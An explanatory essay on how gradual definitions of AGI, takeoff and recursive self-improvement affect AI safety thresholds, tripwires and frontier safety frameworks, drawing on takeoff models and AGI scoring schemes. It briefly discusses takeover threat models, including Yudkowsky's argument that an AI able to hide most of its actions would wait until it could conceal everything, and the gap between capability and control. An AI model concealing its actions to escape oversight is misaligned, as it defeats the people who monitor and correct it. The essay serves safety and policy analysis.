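# Gradual definitions of AGI, takeoff and recursive self-improvement, and what they do to AI safety thresholds

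## Thresholds, continua and tripwires

In AI policy, a capability threshold is a stated level of ability or effect at which a developer or regulator says something must change, such as tighter security, a restricted release or a halt to development. Thresholds work well for distinct events, and people long described the future of advanced AI as a series of them. A machine would reach human-level intelligence, it would design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many researchers and companies now treat these developments as matters of degree, and they have stretched some of the terms to cover things that AI systems already do. But safety policies, contracts and laws still need a point at which somebody has to act.

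Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive work, though some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. An AI system could meet the loosest of these definitions ("most") well before the strictest ("all").

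Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people disagree about how fast and smooth it will be. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next; "full RSI" means an AI designing and building its successor without humans. Both ideas depend on AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might be able to create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no additional computing power. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the speaker said that AI was already speeding up AI progress slightly, through coding assistants and chip design, and expected larger speedups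 later, with AGI as the endpoint.

The choice between these descriptions affects policy. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, examined their letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but a much weaker understanding of how far automation would speed up AI progress. A government that wants to pace this research has to decide when to start, and "close to full automation" does not define a starting point.

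### Three meanings of "gradual"

Someone who calls AGI, takeoff or RSI gradual may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Smooth change* is the empirical claim that an underlying quantity, such as the computing power used in training or the length of task a model can complete, rises without a jump. Repeated measurement can confirm or refute it.

The concept of AGI has *borderline cases*. Nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall, and similarly, two judges who agree on every fact about an AI system may still disagree over whether it is AGI. They would have to settle this by deciding how to use the word, since more data would not help.

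*Widening* is the claim that speakers have extended a word to earlier and weaker stages of the thing it once named. For example, "recursive self-improvement" used to mean a machine rewriting itself. Applying it to engineers working with coding assistants changes the phrase's meaning but nothing about the engineers or the assistants. The claim can be tested by comparing older and newer texts.

Road traffic shows how independent the three are. A car accelerating from rest passes through every speed on the way, and "fast" has plenty of borderline cases, but a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is exact. Danger rises gradually with speed, and legislators picked a number because drivers and police need to share one. People can therefore draw a sharp line even when change is smooth or a concept is vague, provided that they have something to measure and an agreed figure. Widening a concept causes a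 different problem. Suppose people came to call any driving above walking pace "speeding". A rule that only banned "speeding" would then forbid ordinary traffic or, more likely, the police would stop enforcing it, while a limit of 50 kilometres an hour would be unaffected.

A cause that changes smoothly can also have an abrupt effect. When a pan of water is heated on a steady flame at sea level, its temperature climbs evenly until it reaches 100 degrees Celsius. The temperature then stops climbing and the water begins to turn into steam, which takes up about 1,600 times the volume. Someone who had recorded only the temperature up to 95 degrees would have a nearly straight line and no sign of the coming change.

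Whether the consequences of AI progress arrive gradually or suddenly is an open empirical question, and the answer may vary from one ability to another. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear without warning during a model's training and are hard to foresee even with full knowledge of the training set-up. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that future gains may be discontinuous, so risks could appear with little notice. A smooth trend in computing power or test scores is therefore weak evidence on its own that the consequences will be gradual. If they are sudden, a threshold set in advance becomes more valuable, and it has to sit some way below the level of capability at which they occur.

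### How an if-then commitment works

A tripwire is a threshold fixed in advance so that crossing it triggers a response without a fresh debate. An if-then commitment specifies that response, in the form "if a model reaches this threshold, then we will take this measure". The term "if-then commitment" appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which urged major AI companies to name the safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with the evaluation nonprofit METR on early policies of this type, then developed the idea in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) set out the general framework. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published three months later,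 proposed six candidate tripwires. In the second paper, Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure through her to the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

Part of the attraction is political, because people who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment. The worried expect protections soon, and the sceptics expect to do little more than some testing. The agreement seems to depend on both sides interpreting the "if" the same way, which is one reason definitions matter so much here.

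The commitment has four steps: a threshold, a test, a judgement that the threshold has been met, and a response. Karnofsky's worked example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This threshold depends heavily on the meaning of "substantial", which Karnofsky's notes illustrate as a chance above 10 percent for a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Company policies of the time were rarely this specific. They used phrases such as "significantly enabling" a non-expert or "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky complained left a lot of room for interpretation.

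In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds that companies set for AI-assisted hacking and found that they still often used "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them. Among the exceptions, the start-up Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs, and a 2023 OpenAI draft used a doubling of an operator's productivity. OpenAI later removed that figure for reasons the reviewers could not discover.

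A threshold can also be vague about its baseline, the earlier period or condition against which a change is measured. Jackson and colleagues object that many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI models rather than with people working without AI, which they consider the better comparison. If each model is 10 percent more useful to an attacker than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten such releases the latest model is about 2.6 times as useful as the original. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would reveal the cumulative increase.

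Karnofsky's tripwire for AI R&D fires if AI can do all the work of a top company's main capability research teams at similar total cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, by any mechanism, compared with its pace in 2022–2024. The second condition still needs a figure for "dramatically". Where a tripwire called for numbers, Karnofsky generally offered examples in a footnote and left each institution to adjust them to its own risk tolerance.

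**Test.** Ideally, an evaluator would give determined novices the model, give a control group everything except the model, and count how many in each group built a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or have a human expert play a future AI over chat to learn where advice helps most. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were far easier than either, such as question sets on biology and chemistry.

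A model that fails an easy test is probably a long way from the tripwire, but passing the test shows little. Once models pass, evaluators need a harder test, and a vague threshold gives no guidance on what it should contain. Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant evaluation that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well even on that, he argues, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability, because they have no practical way left to check.

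Tests can also underestimate a model, which may do better with other prompts, extra training or additional tools. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when tests show that a model is near the tripwire. Anthropic's first policy had such a buffer. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold safety margin.

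A person or committee has to decide whether test results mean that a threshold has been crossed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing on further evaluation, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The standard of proof mattered a great deal in those cases, because a rule that applies when a company "cannot rule out" an ability will take effect earlier, perhaps much earlier, than one that requires a demonstration. If the policy does not specify the standard, whoever makes the decision will choose it.

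Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They could not tell from most of the policies who held the final decision or a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Jackson and colleagues object that a strict yes-or-no cut-off hides how uncertain the evidence is, and argue that developers should estimate probabilities of harm. That would make the judgement more honest, but it would not remove the need for a threshold, because someone must still decide which probability is too high.

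**Response.** In the weapons example, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot meet those conditions, it should neither deploy nor keep the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. Real policies are usually less strict. Stelling and colleagues found steps as large as a pause qualified by "may consider" and "as appropriate", as well as promises to develop safeguards later. In the versions they scored, OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge whether their safeguards were adequate partly by what competitors were doing.

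Karnofsky himself defends an escape clause that applies if a less careful rival is about to build something more capable, since a promise that binds only responsible companies could give irresponsible ones the lead. Such a clause at least states a condition that outsiders can check. A promise to respond "as appropriate" includes no such condition, so the company can still choose its response freely, however exact the threshold is.

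### Frontier safety frameworks

Most if-then commitments are now part of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish such a framework, and 12 companies published or updated theirs in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management AI developers currently use. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. They differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require tests and how much buffer they leave. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, they typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold.

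According to the report, nobody yet knows whether the frameworks work, partly because outside checks on compliance are rare. Stelling and colleagues are more critical of the frameworks' texts, which they scored between 8 and 34 percent, with a median of 18. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its document.

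The wording has also begun to have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. These fines give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them loosely. Legislators have often set their own thresholds like speed limits, using an easily measured quantity as a proxy for the thing that concerns them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts companies' capability thresholds with regulators' limits on training compute, which serve as such a proxy.

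### Forecasts and tripwires

There is a fair case that gradual definitions should improve forecasts. A forecaster who predicts a curve can check it against new data every few months, whereas one who predicts the date of a single event may wait years to learn anything, and may then find that people dispute whether the event has happened. But as with the pan of water, a forecast can track the measured quantity very closely and still miss the effect that people cared about.

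Gradual definitions may weaken tripwires. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that somebody could have written in 2020, such as AI showing what looks like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them. The list was written in hindsight and no company ever signed it, so it is not evidence of a broken promise. It does illustrate how conditions that would once have seemed alarming can be met gradually, without any single moment when someone had to decide whether to pause.

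Karnofsky conceded something close to this in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He wrote that if-then commitments fit poorly with risks that build up over many smaller incidents, which people may handle better by watching and reacting. The commitments are meant for dangers that require preparation. How well they suit the automation of AI research therefore depends on which kind of danger it turns out to be, and on whether anyone can tell before it is well under way.

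## Takeoff: from a sudden jump to a smooth but steep curve

The oldest version of the idea treats takeoff as a single event. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

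This passage lacks a step, although a Gizmodo article on superintelligence calls it a "simple and elegant proof". Good's premises imply that the machine could build a better successor, but not how much better each successor would be or how long it would take to build. If every generation added half as much ability as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and make a similar objection. They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of something else it needs, such as computing power.

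Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this missing step on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a local and sudden takeoff, in which one project's AI improved itself far beyond anything else in the world. He argued that one improvement often makes the next possible, and that a new AI might have large amounts of computing power already available to it. He thought steady growth unlikely because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and at any other rate the process would either stall or accelerate explosively. Hanson expected many small improvements to accumulate slowly across many organisations, with no sharp break.

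They disagreed about where a takeoff would happen as well as how quickly. These are separate questions, since an entire industry could improve together very quickly, or one company could pull ahead slowly. Most of the later argument has been about speed.

### Christiano's test

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the probability he gives to a fast takeoff at about one in three.

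Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, because a year in which output doubles will normally also fall inside a four-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth at roughly six times the current rate.

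Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He concludes that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI and should already transform the economy. In the fast scenario, as he describes it, economic growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without passing through 30 percent.

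A slow takeoff therefore means more change earlier. Suppose superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the world of 2038 still looks much like today's, whereas in a slow one, AI has already upended the economy by then. A government that expects a slow takeoff should expect large disruptions before the most dangerous systems exist.

Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in an online discussion, later published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He called the "more change earlier" framing disingenuous, because the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on which theory is right. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. Both men seem to be right about their own comparisons. A slow takeoff brings change forward if we hold the arrival date of superintelligence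 fixed, but it may not if we instead hold today's state of AI fixed.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the second premise. An hour before the first nuclear pile at the University of Chicago became critical, it was already almost critical but produced little power. He made the same point about deception. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait, and to act only once it is certain of hiding everything. He wrote that historians will always be able to find some aspect of a development that was "continuous on some level", but that the consequences can still be abrupt.

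Christiano had conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his argument. He thought the best case against him was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI developers will aim directly at usefulness, and people tend to make steady progress on what they aim at. Yudkowsky countered that this explained why AI might differ from evolution, but not what curve AI would follow.

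Even if Christiano's reply is correct, it supports smooth growth in a model's usefulness much better than smooth growth in its most dangerous abilities, and this limit matters for safety thresholds. He wrote that features of a technology which nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time", and few developers set out to improve a model's ability to conceal its actions or to help with a biological weapon.

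World output is also a poor gauge of AI progress. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back the economic effects of new AI, so in his main scenario output stays on trend at 5 percent growth a year until everybody suddenly dies. As an example of such delays, he described a vaccine that scientists can design in a day but that then spends months in approval.

Christiano's test can even give the wrong result when AI develops smoothly, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose that AI produces 1 percent of world output and that its contribution quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. Starting from 100, total output would reach 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, although it grew by less than 80 percent over the four years before that. The test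 therefore counts this takeoff as fast, even though AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout. If the contribution tripled each year instead, the takeoff would count as slow.

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023, used a measure closer to the technology. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He also separated growth in capabilities from growth in their impact. His model had no sudden jump, but he still gave a 40 percent chance that takeoff would last under a year and a 70 percent chance that it would last under three years, if training AGI took about 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms.

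### A threshold inside a smooth equation

A simple equation shows how growth can be smooth and explosive at once. Let A be the level of AI capability, and let its rate of change depend on its current level:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here k sets the pace, and p describes how strongly existing capability feeds into further improvement. The relative growth rate, meaning growth as a share of the current level, is k·A^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

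The table shows three curves that all start at A = 1 with k = 0.5 per year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | diverges |

All three curves are smooth until the third one diverges, and after a year they are still close together. But their long-run behaviour differs in kind, with the divide at exactly p = 1. A gradual process can therefore have a real threshold in the strength of the feedback rather than in the level of capability. The Chicago pile, which Yudkowsky uses as an example, had such a threshold. It became critical when each fission caused, on average, at least one more, and its builders approached that point in small steps.

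The equation supports Yudkowsky's claim in the 2008 debate that steady exponential growth needs a precise balance, since such growth occurs only at p = 1. But growth can continue at lower values of p. At p = 0.5, capability still quadruples in four years and keeps rising, so a wide range of outcomes lies between a stall and an explosion.

Christiano's test also does not distinguish explosive growth from other kinds of growth. If world output had long followed a curve with p = 1.5, it would complete a four-year doubling nearly ten years before the singularity and begin its first one-year doubling about three and a half years before it. This counts as a slow takeoff by his definition, even though output grows without limit as the singularity approaches.

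Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how automation could push p across the threshold. In a standard economic model of research, two effects slow progress. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, with strength β. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, with λ at most 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, p equals 1 − β, which is always below 1. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. The exponent p then becomes 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. For example, if β is 0.4 and λ is 0.7, full automation raises p from 0.6 to 1.3, even though ideas are no easier to find.

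In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a different method to reach a similar threshold. He adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the number of people each patient infects. In his model, it is the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

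The threshold does not correspond to any particular level of capability, and Burtsev stresses that the speed of progress is a poor guide to it. In the equation above, suppose a company doubles the pace of the p = 0.5 process to k = 1 by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. After one year that process reaches 2.25, ahead of the explosive p = 1.5 process at 1.78. Both reach 4 after two years, but a year later the boosted process is at 6.25 and the explosive one is at 16. In the first year, a tripwire set at "capability doubles within a year" would have flagged only the boosted process, even though its percentage growth was slowing.

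Burtsev also returns to the older question of where takeoff happens. If organisations share improvements through papers, software and staff, the field can cross the threshold while each organisation alone stays below it. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on enough to give the other a further 0.4. Neither would sustain amplification alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This takeoff would be spread across organisations, as Hanson expected, and checking each company separately against the threshold would not reveal it.

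### The time between generations

Few people who use these equations expect capability to become infinite. Ord takes a singularity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must become dominant before the critical date. He also argues that real AI development is much less likely to head towards a singularity than the equation suggests, because the equation treats feedback as instantaneous.

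In practice, an AI system cannot help build its successor until somebody has trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is finite at every date, however large the improvements become.

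If improvements in the p = 1.5 process take effect only once a year, capability at year four is about 8.8 rather than infinite. It then rises to about 22, 72 and 380 over the next three years. Growth is still faster than exponential, because capability multiplies by a larger factor each year, but the curve never becomes vertical.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. If generation times instead shrank in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would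 grow without limit and no singularity would occur. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The improvements need not get larger, and can even shrink slowly.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can bring generation times close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around its own model, take seconds, but they cover a small part of AI development and would probably stop producing gains. Designing better training methods takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. He thinks the likely sequence is exponential growth at human speed, then faster-than-exponential growth while generation times fall, then exponential growth at machine speed once they stop falling, and finally a plateau.

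Burtsev's model also contains a delay, which leads to a compatible limit. Extra researchers and computing power speed up amplification only until the length of the development cycle limits it. With a reproduction number of 2 and a one-year cycle, the effect of an improvement can at most double each year, however much a company spends.

Ord's result implies that growth would not become vertical in most plausible versions of the intelligence explosion, but exponential growth at machine speed could still be far too fast for anyone to manage. The result also suggests generation time as a new measure to track, and Ord proposes that governments could require leading AI companies to report it.

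### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, made a first attempt to estimate whether AI research has crossed the threshold. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They avoid the term RSI because people use it for too many things; Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, uses it only for full RSI.

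Cunningham and colleagues state their condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent, which is p in the equation above. They add up two feedback effects of better algorithms. Existing algorithms directly affect how easily researchers find new ones, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. Suppose that algorithms which are 1 percent more efficient speed up further improvement by 0.4 percent directly and by 0.5 percent through better AI. The total is 0.9, so progress would gradually slow unless people kept adding researchers or chips. Economists have found that the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

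To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. On these figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

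The evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

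This conclusion is uncertain in both directions. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, the estimate would fall to about 4 percent per point. But they also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold as they assume. With that change alone, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, and the authors believe the gain per point has been increasing.

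In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid one. Bottlenecks are the main reason for doubt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which acceleration starts and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining parts. They also think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in areas where computers can check answers easily, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy.

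Better data would narrow the range, but Ord doubts that measurements could settle whether growth ends in a singularity. That depends on how feedback behaves at every later level of capability, which nobody can observe in advance. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. The long-run outcome is also extremely sensitive to small differences near this threshold, where measurements of AI capability are too noisy to show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

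Whether a trend is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim that AI progress is steady or accelerating needs to specify the measure.

### Smooth growth and safeguards

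The gradualists established that an intelligence explosion does not require a jump. Good's argument depended on a machine that surpassed people at everything, whereas in the newer models feedback strengthens while humans still do much of the work. Researchers can therefore try to measure that feedback before full automation. The original dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky remains unsettled, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone one.

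Some people use the gradual view to argue that takeoff should start sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this argument and associates it with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The argument is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if it starts soon. It also holds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so the world should accept an earlier start in exchange for a slower takeoff. This argument depends on takeoff being slow as well as continuous. Davidson's model was continuous, but he still guessed that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in under a year unless people chose to slow down.

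Ord gives an even simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve would keep the same shape, with no singularity and no new threshold, but the world would still have to absorb a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

Safety depends on how quickly capability grows compared with the means of controlling it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe this as a gap between capability and control, which widens whenever capability rises faster. They add that a widening gap can still be safe if the safeguards began with enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. Nobody has a common scale for capability and control, so the gap is useful for organising questions but can't be calculated.

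Suppose a company needs one year to build a safeguard and starts when its models are within a factor of two of a dangerous level. On the p = 0.5 curve in the table, capability rises by 56 percent in the first year and by less each year after, so the company always finishes in time. On the p = 1.5 curve, capability rises by 78 percent in the first year, 125 percent in the second and 300 percent in the third. A factor-of-two buffer is then large enough in the first year but too small in the second, and by the third year the company would need to start when its models were still a factor of four away.

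## AGI: from one milestone to levels and scores

Around 2000, most AI researchers were building programs for a single job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A small group wanted a name to distinguish these programs from the more general machine they thought the field had stopped pursuing. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over AGI, credits the name "artificial general intelligence" to Shane Legg, who suggested it for a book and later co-founded DeepMind. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but the group did not know of his paper.

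People could treat AGI as a single future event without agreeing on what it was, because no program of the time came close to any version of it. By 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". He said so in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, adding that people would probably not even agree on the year it arrived.

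### The DeepMind grid

The first influential scale came from a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared nine existing definitions of AGI. All of them required some generality, meaning breadth of tasks, but some set no standard for how well a system had to perform. The paper made performance and generality the two axes of a grid.

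| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
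| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but handled mathematics and factual questions at the Emerging level, so its overall rating was Emerging.

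The grid shows that some apparent disagreements about AI systems were really about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging. They place Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent. They place the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional.

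Morris and colleagues give exact figures for the performance axis but not for the generality axis. A model that reaches the 50th percentile on 70 of 100 tasks is Competent if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 90 percent. They expected the right share to be very high, though probably below 100 percent, and declined to name it. They also left open which tasks belong on the list. There is therefore no agreed test for the Competent level, which they thought might bring rapid social change.

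The grid labels ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", which applies the term AGI to a system that most earlier definitions excluded. Anyone who leaves out the word "Emerging" can then cite DeepMind to support a claim that AGI has been achieved.

Each level comes with expected risks, such as job losses at Expert and loss of control at Exceptional and above, but no required response. The group suggested linking the grid to Anthropic's safety levels, which do prescribe safeguards. The group also put autonomy on a separate scale, because a developer can choose to give a very capable system little freedom.

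### A percentage score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of tasks that the grid lacked. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led the work. The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results.

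The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, which are worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. Evaluators use the best tests available to judge by hand which abilities a model has, then add up the points. A total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

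| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but the scores in three of the ten domains did not change, including long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero. Tests of that domain include asking a model about the plot of a film the user showed it last weekend. Developers partly compensate for the gap by giving a model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that can make a system look more general than it is.

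"A Definition of AGI" warns that its total score can mislead. A model could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage, a condition the paper compares to amnesia. The paper also compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but a sum lets strong domains make up for weak ones. If the score were instead the lowest of the ten domain results, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and it makes speed on simple tasks count as much as reasoning. For these reasons, the paper recommends publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

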